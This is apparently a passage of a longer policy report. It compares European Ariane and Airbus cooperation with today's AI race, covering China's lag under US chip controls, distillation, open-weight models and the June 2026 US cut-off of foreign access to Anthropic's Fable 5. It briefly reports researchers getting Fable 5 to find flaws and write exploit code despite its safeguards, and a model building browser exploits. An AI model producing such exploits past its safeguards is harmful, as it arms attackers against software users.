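In December 1972 the French minister Jean Charbonnel proposed a new launcher to his European colleagues. According to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*, France would carry the risk and pay most of the cost, with its partners paying 40 percent, but France would be the prime contractor. Airbus' *Europe enters the Space Age* recounts that French officials had watched Europa fail without anyone in overall control and were determined not to repeat that.

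On 21 September 1973 the partners signed the *Arrangement between certain European Governments and the European Space Research Organisation* (ESRO) (Tractatenblad, 1974), which put the French space agency CNES in charge of development. ESRO supervised CNES on behalf of the other governments until the European Space Agency (ESA) took over in 1975. A board of the participating states took most decisions by simple majority, so the other members could outvote France. They could also appeal to the board against CNES's choice of contractor. But CNES ran the work from day to day, and France paid for the CNES project team on top of its share of the budget.

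The agreement also settled in advance who would pay if costs rose. Members would share an overrun of up to 20 percent of the budget in proportion to their contributions, and France alone would cover the next 15 percent. For example, if France's share of a budget of 100 was 60 and the cost reached 135, France would pay 87 and its partners 48. No state could withdraw while these rules applied. If the cost rose more than 35 percent above the budget, France no longer had to cover the excess, and the members had to decide together what to do. ELDO's small members had asked for a limit like this but failed to get it.

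Firms received contracts in proportion to what their governments paid. ESRO had already found this rule, which it called "just return", hard to apply. It divided each state's share of the technically interesting contracts by its share of the contributions to get a "return coefficient". A state with a coefficient below 1 was in effect paying for its competitors' industry. By the mid-1960s France's coefficient was about 2, Italy's about 0.75, and Spain's and Denmark's between 0.3 and 0.4. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites that had gone far over budget and given its firms very little work.

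ESRO encouraged firms to form international consortia, and when bids were otherwise about equal, it favoured those that included companies from states with low coefficients. This made membership worthwhile for the weaker states, but it also meant ESRO did not always choose contractors purely on merit. A larger change let governments choose which programmes to join. When France threatened to leave ESRO in 1970 unless everyone accepted a European launcher, the Dutch replied that "unanimity cannot be commanded and participation cannot be compulsory". The settlement of 1971 and 1973 made only the science programme compulsory. France paid most of the cost of Ariane and controlled it, and West Germany did the same for Europe's part in the Shuttle programme.

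Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, on 24 December 1979. Two of the next four flights failed, but the rocket still attracted customers. In 1980 the Europeans founded the company Arianespace to sell launches. CNES took 34 percent of the capital, and each manufacturer's stake depended on how much of the rocket it supplied, as a founder recalled in Via Satellite. This gave the firms that earned most from building Ariane a strong interest in selling it. In 1984 Ariane won 40 percent of the world's communications satellite launch business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned*.

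French leadership did not permanently solve the problem of organisation. In 2003, after several failures of the later Ariane 5, ESA took back control of the programme from CNES. Via Satellite's *ESA Regains Control Over Ariane 5 Program* (2003) quotes an ESA official who complained that production "was spread over too many contractors". An agency with formal authority over a project can still lose track of it if it divides the work too widely.

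### Airbus and the partner that left

In the mid-1960s the United States produced 82 percent of the non-communist world's aerospace output, Britain 7.4 percent and France 3.7 percent, according to Lynch and Johnman. European firms had several competing plans for a large short-range airliner. Airbus says in its company history that it was becoming clear that none would sell enough if the firms built them all.

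Suppose it costs £200 million to develop an airliner and European manufacturers can expect to sell 400 between them. If they build four rival designs and each sells 100, each has to recover £2 million of development cost per aircraft, compared with £500,000 for a single shared design. The partners save this money even if working together doesn't make them better engineers, and the saving is largest in industries where development is expensive and the market is small.

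In September 1967 France, Britain and West Germany agreed to develop the A300. France and Britain would each do 37.5 percent of the work and West Germany 25 percent. The French company Sud Aviation would lead the airframe design, and in exchange the aircraft would use British Rolls-Royce engines, as Kingsley-Jones explains. France would make the cockpit, the control systems and parts of the fuselage, West Germany most of the fuselage, and Britain the wings.

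Britain, which was to do more than a third of the work, withdrew from the project in April 1969. Lynch and Johnman quote a later verdict that this was "one of the stupidest industrial policy decisions ever made by a British government". *Perfidious Albion* is more forgiving, and argues that several pressures at the time made it hard for the government to take a firm line. According to the Avro Heritage Museum, the British firm Hawker Siddeley chose to stay on and made the wings as a subcontractor, so the project kept the factory that knew how to make them. France and West Germany went ahead with a smaller version that could use American engines.

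Britain soon had a chance to return. In December 1970 the minister responsible, Frederick Corfield, gave Parliament the costs of two options (Hansard, 1970). A purely British airliner, the BAC 311, and its new Rolls-Royce engine would cost the government about £144 million. Rejoining the A300 would cost about £30 million, or £100 million with the same engine. With the engine included in both options, pooling would have saved less than a third of the public cost. The government rejected both.

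British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley, finally joined in January 1979 with a 20 percent stake, roughly in line with the work it would get. The government lent it £50 million. France and West Germany kept 37.9 percent each, and the Spanish firm CASA held the rest. Hansard (1978) shows that the partners also raised the majority needed for major decisions from 75 percent to more than 80 percent. If votes followed the stakes, France and West Germany together had 75.8 percent, just enough to outvote Britain under the old rule. Under the new rule, even all three other partners together could not outvote Britain, because they had exactly 80 percent.

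Full membership of Airbus let British equipment makers compete for work on the same terms as French and German ones, but the early effect was small. The British makers expected to supply 7 or 8 percent of the value of the new A310, excluding equipment that airlines bought themselves, which was about the same share as on the A300 (Hansard 1979).

Government loans paid for much of Airbus's development. Governments lent companies part of the cost of developing a new aircraft and were repaid from its sales, so taxpayers shared the loss if it sold badly. According to Hansard (1990), Britain lent British Aerospace £249.3 million for the A320 and up to £450 million for the A330 and A340. FlightGlobal reported that a later loan of £123 million covered about a third of the company's costs on two new versions of the A340. Britain had usually done badly out of such loans, but sales of the A320 repaid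 its loan several times over, according to Hayward. The American government regarded the loans as unfair subsidies and took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2004.

### What organisation explains

Ariane and Airbus divided their work by country, as Europa did, yet they succeeded. The difference is that CNES had authority over the whole Ariane design and Sud Aviation over the whole Airbus design, while nobody had it for Europa. ESRO's record also suggests that central authority mattered. ESRO had a central fund and a management that placed contracts, and it put satellites into orbit while ELDO was failing, though it used American rockets and had an easier task.

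Lack of money is a poor explanation for Europa's failure. Its budget rose from £70 million to almost four times that. Ariane's development budget was smaller, at 2,060 million francs, or roughly £170 million at early 1973 exchange rates, even though prices were much higher by then. However, CNES had gained experience on Europa, and its engineers had seen how not to run a large project, so some of ELDO's spending also benefited Ariane. We cannot know how Europa would have done under a single agency, because the German third stage would still have been the work of beginners.

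Money better explains why the partners accepted central authority. France could insist on running Ariane because it was paying about 60 percent of the cost and covering most of the risk. No member of ELDO paid as much as 40 percent, and three of them could veto the budget. A coalition of equals may find it much harder to agree on a leader, although the Airbus partners managed it by giving one country the lead on the airframe and another the lead on the engines.

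Europe also benefited from demand, because airlines and satellite operators wanted an alternative to American suppliers. The Americans made the mistake of relying heavily on the Shuttle, which never became as cheap as they had promised, so Ariane, an ordinary rocket designed in the early 1970s, could still win orders in the 1980s. It would have had a harder time if the Americans had kept improving their own rockets.

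### A race in months

| Project | Agreement | First working product | Position in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europa | Spring 1962 | None | None |
| Ariane | September 1973 | December 1979 (75 months) | 40 percent of communications satellite launches in 1984 |
| Airbus | September 1967 | May 1974, when the A300 entered service (80 months) | 30 percent of wide-body sales by 1982, by its own claim; more deliveries than Boeing in 2003 |

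Airbus took about 36 years to overtake Boeing. Europe could tolerate that delay because nobody expected Boeing or NASA to use its lead to disarm European governments. Those governments lost money, jobs and some independence while they were behind, but they could still buy American aircraft and launches, with some restrictions. A late entrant can also win a share of a market, whereas a power that comes second to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage may get nothing.

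Rocket and airliner technology also changed slowly. Airlines fly the same model for decades, and the specification the partners agreed for Ariane in 1973 was still useful in 1979. If the leader's AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow more than 400,000-fold in the 75 months Ariane took to fly, and a design fixed at the start would be worthless by the end. Plans for a shared AI laboratory that cite Airbus or CERN as a precedent need to account for this difference.

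Even the negotiations would take too long in such a race. ELDO's founding states first met in Strasbourg on 30 January 1961, according to ESA's *ELDO Annual Reports*, and their convention took effect 37 months later, although some of the work had started by then. The members of ESRO and ELDO took eight years to settle whether Europe should have its own launcher. They agreed on Ariane much faster because one state brought a design and most of the money, but the agreement was still signed nine months after Charbonnel's proposal.

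## How China stayed close to the AI frontier under chip controls

Europe could spend more than six years on its first successful airliners and rockets because those technologies changed slowly. China is trying to match AI models that the leading American laboratories replace every few months. Since October 2022, American export controls (legal restrictions on passing goods, software or knowledge to foreigners) have also limited China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Even so, Chinese laboratories have kept producing models about as good as the best American ones from four to seven months earlier.

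### Four years of controls and reversals

The first chip controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese laboratories then scrambled to develop their own models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, kept selling to China by making weaker versions of its chips that stayed within the limits. Washington tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer, on condition that Nvidia pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from them.

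In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip but still two generations behind Nvidia's best. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, whose default had been to refuse such sales, began judging each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers did, an independent US laboratory had to test them, and the government took a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States.

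Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld approval for large imports because it wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

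Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why, The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H20 and H200 are both Hopper chips, so the halt appears to cover both. The American licensing policy for the H200 was still in place.

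### Getting by with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), combined.

Chinese laboratories have tried to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train its R1 model, released in January 2025, and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as many for its comparable o1. DeepSeek had found a way to reduce the memory a model needs to process a long text. It had also simplified reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In DeepSeek's method, the model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average,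 so DeepSeek did not have to train a second model to estimate how good each answer should be.

More efficient training helps a follower catch up only if the leader cannot use the same methods. DeepSeek published its methods, so OpenAI and Anthropic could read them too. If both sides halve the computation needed to train a model, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold. Copying the leader's ideas is more promising. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built similar models within months. But each copy needs a new training run, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving its own models during that time.

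Developers can save time by keeping the old base model and improving only post-training, the last stage of training, in which they teach the model to carry out tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to the announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), both use the same base model, and "every gain comes from post-training".

Washington cannot stop China from using chips made in China, but it can slow their production, because the controls also cover manufacturing equipment. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less certain about the longer run. By keeping out the H200, Beijing gives its own chipmakers customers but deprives its AI laboratories of a lot of computing power. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could be linked and run at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could repeat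 the training of GPT-5 in a little over three days, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Beijing's import policy suggests that it agrees with Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and used to argue that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors.

Some companies had also stockpiled chips. The hedge fund that owns DeepSeek bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the first controls took effect. A stockpile loses value quickly when each new generation of chips is much more powerful, so it helps for a few years at most. Smugglers have brought other chips into China.

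### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in a data centre in Malaysia. For years the controls largely did not cover such rentals. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a company based in China, or in 21 other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. It also reports that chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences in most cases, because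 the US government thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 of these chips would take about five months to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.2, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.2 × 10^24 operations to train. Training GPT-5 would take them seven years. The threshold therefore allows enough computing power for small training runs and for running finished models, but not for training a frontier model (one of the most capable).

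The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Licensed sales to China had been under $10 billion a year. The forecast covers everything in the rule, so not all of that money comes from Chinese tenants, but renting had probably become a much larger source of computing power for China than buying chips. The rule may not last in this form. The Commerce Department had earlier asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, which suggests doubts about whether it already had that authority, and China has promised countermeasures.

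### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation is a way to give a model some of the abilities of a stronger one. A laboratory sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Beijing denies the American accusations.

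Epoch AI's review suggests that distillation can cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, though the studies it draws on measure different things. Distillation also needs little data, since about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

The student model also has to be large enough for distillation to work well. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 62.1 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind, and laboratories probably still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning in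 many settings. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but does not remove it.

Anthropic and OpenAI could also make distillation much harder by keeping their best models for themselves or for a few trusted firms, but they would lose revenue.

### Giving the models away

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. After DeepSeek released R1 this way, several other Chinese laboratories did the same, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models. This suits developers short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own. Those users also save money. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can do many routine tasks at as little as a fiftieth of the cost (*AI race splits in two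 as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

Publication also lets Chinese laboratories build on one another's work. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, uses an architecture close to that of DeepSeek-V3. The laboratories are loosely pooling their research, without a treaty or arguments over who pays, although the leader can read everything they publish too. Alibaba, however, has recently moved towards keeping its models closed, and other companies may do the same once their models are valuable enough to sell.

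### How far behind

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the lag. This rule was generous, since it treated the open model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

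Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the strict and generous rules differ. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November. By the strict rule, it was at least five months behind at release. By the generous rule, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model, because the margins of error are several points wide. The leading open models in Epoch AI's data are Chinese, and Kimi K2.6 outscored the closed model that Alibaba released on the same day, so the lag of open models reasonably approximates China's lag.

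The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, perhaps because their developers tune them for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. Some of the difference may arise because testers run Chinese models through outside services, which can make the models perform worse.

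Measurements of cyber ability are the most relevant for defence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best American models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

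AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on this longer task. AISI gives this test less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer networks of this kind and they contain no active defenders.

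The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and found its general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Most recently, in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index built from cyber tests.

| Tester | What it measured | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
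| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open model each day, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

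China's lag shows no clear trend. AISI's tests showed the cyber lag shrinking from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag had grown slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

These figures measure the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched. A follower planning its defence needs to know how long it will take to match the newest American model, which may take longer after a sudden advance. AISI saw such an advance in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same advance. In May Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reports, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American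 ones on key tests. American laboratories may also have stronger models that they have not released.

Under the controls, China has stayed no more than about a year behind by any of these measures. Nobody knows how large the lag would be without the controls, but Chinese laboratories might have caught up if they had been able to buy as many chips as they wanted.

### A better model or more copies of it

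Even if China made up the months by which its models lag, it would still have fewer chips than the United States, and chips limit how many copies of a trained model a country can run. On Segal's figures, the United States has about five times China's computing power, so it could run about five copies of the same model for every Chinese one.

For cyber defence, the quality of the model seems to matter more than the number of times it is run. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, so a government could test its own networks 10,000 times for less than half a million dollars. But those runs could still miss weaknesses that a better model would find. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to plan that far ahead.

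Even a military at war may not need many AI chips. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the American military's main AI targeting system used about 20 billion tokens a day at its peak during the 2026 campaign against Iran. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, those tokens would cost around $9,000 a day. Prices vary with the task, but a large state could afford a hundred times that amount.

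AI research needs far more computing power, because laboratories use most of theirs for experiments. As models take over more of the research, a country with five times the chips can run five times as many artificial researchers. Epoch AI expects this effect to become important within a few years, and says it could widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of chips stays the same. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. China's safety therefore depends mostly on the quality of its best model today, but in a few years that quality will depend largely on its chips.

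### Staying a few months behind on purpose

A follower could choose to settle for this position, an approach known as a fast-follower strategy. Späth argues that most states do not need their own frontier model, because open models keep closing the gap within months. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Reed suggested that America's allies could build a fast follower themselves and publish it, so that the world's best open model would no longer be Chinese. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the Americans would hate the idea.

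One of his reasons was that it would set a deadline for every defensive operation. If an American model gains a dangerous ability in January, defenders have until May to prepare, because by then terrorists and hostile states could download a model with the same ability. In an example from Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It used the code of security fixes, which Firefox's makers publish before users receive the update.

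The danger is real, but Chinese laboratories have already set that deadline. An allied model with the same lag would add little to the danger unless it came out sooner or the Chinese laboratories stopped publishing theirs. A follower could also keep its model private and use it only for its own defence, but it would then lose the foreign users who run it on their own chips.

Leicht also pointed out that American companies worth about a trillion dollars rely on selling exclusive models, and would have only four months to do so before a free model undercut them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. Competition from open models has evidently not stopped the leader from growing yet. If it does, China gains, because American laboratories will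 have less revenue to spend on chips. An ally that relies on American protection has more to lose than China does by damaging American companies.

Leicht doubts that fast following would work anyway. Some followers do all the research themselves, but more slowly, so they pay almost as much as the leader and never have the best model to sell. Others copy and distil what the leader releases, which is cheaper but works only while the leader keeps releasing it. The American government showed that it can take a frontier model off the market when it cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

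His most serious objection is that even a lag of a few months may be dangerous. A leader could use that time to gain a growing advantage in research, and he thinks a realistic lead might be closer to twelve months than four. If capability doubles every four months, a leader a year ahead is eight times as capable. A fast follower needs some other defence during that period. China has nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union had its army in Europe before it tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Most middle powers have no comparable deterrent and would be trying to follow with far fewer chips than China.

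## The June 2026 cut-off of Claude Fable 5 and reliance on a leader's models

Most middle powers buy access to American frontier models rather than building their own or trying to follow a few months behind, so they depend on the leader's willingness to sell. In June 2026 the American government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and customers everywhere lost access to them for almost three weeks.

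### From a restricted preview to a worldwide shutdown

Foreign governments had worried about access since April, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group instead of the public. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to use the model first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, the group consisted of 12 partners (mainly American technology companies and banks) and over 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. American agencies and Britain's AISI also had access. The European Union was offered access only after talks, and most other governments got none.

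Early in June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let American agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Compliance is voluntary, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that the order puts the American government ahead of every other partner and that a classified threshold determines which models it covers.

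Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request that looked dangerous. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned to admit more partners "in consultation with the US government", so foreign applicants already depended partly on Washington.

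At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

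The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the order in a letter. He feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code exploiting a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed a letter asking the government to drop the controls.

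The legal basis was also doubtful. Export experts told Reuters that customers use these models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The same doubt applied to American attempts to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The table uses the dates from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

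| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Everyone | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Some American organisations |
| From 1 July | Everyone | Some American organisations at first, with wider access still under discussion on 30 June |

### Allies protest and Washington settles with Anthropic

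European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He called the episode a further reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty (The Star, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said it showed the danger of relying on a few American suppliers (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). He later compared it to the 2008 financial crisis.

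Britain asked for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies then met Trump and the heads of the AI companies in France, but RUSI says that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

There is little sign that the allies' protests changed anything. Anthropic got its models back by promising the American government that it would look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for future models, report malicious activity and give American agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and the fear that foreign rivals would gain ground, but that no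 official had confirmed this. The allies were not party to the settlement, and it gave them no protection against another cut-off.

Britain's case is the most instructive because it had more to offer than most countries. AISI had tested both models before their release, and a minister told the House of Lords that the government had used the findings to advise British companies and regulators (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Despite AISI's expertise, Britain got no exemption in June, and by September it was also losing early access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had given no public reason when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

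### What the followers lost

A model like Mythos helps a defender by reading a program's code, finding a flaw and, if necessary, writing an attack to prove that the flaw is real. An engineer or the model itself then writes the repair. An attacker can use the same model to find flaws and write attacks, so a state that gets it months after its enemies may be repairing flaws they have already used.

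Fable 5 was of limited use for cyber defence, because its classifiers sent requests related to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. The more serious loss for foreign defenders was Mythos 5, but few of them had access to it. Those who did had been using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered about as good as Mythos 5 or slightly weaker. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order did not affect its other models. If that included Mythos Preview, the immediate damage to foreign cyber defence was small.

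Ordinary users probably suffered more. According to The Next Web, British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning. They could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, but switching took some effort and meant some loss of quality.

Followers also benefit when Americans fix software. If Microsoft uses Mythos to fix Windows, a Canadian hospital that installs the update is safer too. But American companies have little reason to check software that only a Canadian tax office or a Dutch water authority uses. Those organisations need a model of their own, or someone willing to run one for them.

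RUSI warns that governments focused on the best models may leave basic weaknesses unrepaired, such as poor login controls. The British minister said in the Lords that many basic precautions also make attacks using the new models less effective. A state that has neglected these precautions can improve its defences a good deal without asking anyone for access to the models.

If capability doubles every four months, a follower stuck with the same models for 19 days falls behind by about 11 percent. That is tolerable unless there is a war during those days. A permanent cut-off would be far worse, because the follower would probably have to fall back on Chinese open-weight models, which lag by several months. Followers cannot prepare for a cut-off by hoarding, since AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled", as *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and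 Winter-Levy, points out.

Until 26 June, American companies had no access to the models either, so their foreign competitors did not fall behind them. American companies lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. Once developers can check nationality, a leader will be able to bar foreigners with much less harm to its own economy. The days after 26 June, when some American organisations had Mythos 5 back and partners abroad were still waiting, are a better guide to a deliberate cut-off.

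### Paying for access with data centres and investment

Four months before the cut-off, Chatham House published *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a research paper that gives a middle power four options. Such a country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several sources. By June Chatham House had reduced the choice to alignment or coordination. It granted that the next big advance in cyber capability was unlikely to come from outside the two superpowers, which is a good reason to align with one of them. But nine days before the directive, it warned that alignment "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis".

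Chatham House preferred that middle powers coordinate by sharing information about threats, sending rapid response teams across borders and negotiating with AI companies as a bloc. This is cheap and would help during an attack, but it does not give any of them a model that finds flaws. They would still need the leader's permission to use one, unless they built their own together.

A state might instead offer the developer something in return for guaranteed access. The most popular idea is to host its data centres. A government can tax, inspect and regulate data centres on its own soil, and Phillips-Robins and his co-authors compare the leverage this could provide to that of the oil exporters in OPEC. They think that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing power (the European Union has less than 5 percent) would be enough to do real harm if the host could credibly threaten to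 take it offline.

Hosting the data centres that ran Fable 5 would not have protected a country from the June cut-off. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a British customer would have lost access even if the model ran on computers in Britain. A developer's contract cannot guarantee that its government will allow access. The host country could retaliate by shutting the data centre, but its own companies would probably be among the first to lose service. It could also try to seize the computers, but without regular updates from the developer the model would soon be out of date.

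Data centres also take a long time to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how many months typically pass between a project's approval and its first running chips.

| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (before the 2026 war with Iran) | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

A British project approved in June 2026 would therefore start in about April 2029. The host has little hold over the developer before then, because the chips are the most expensive part and usually arrive last.

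Investment would be quicker. Anthropic announced plans for a stock market listing in June, and governments with large funds could buy shares in return for promises of access. Shareholders cannot overrule an export control either, but an investor would still share in the profits if it lost access to the models. If most of the world's income ends up with a few American companies, owning part of them may be the best protection a small rich state can buy. The shares would protect its wealth but do little for its security.

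### Leverage from chips and the machines that make them

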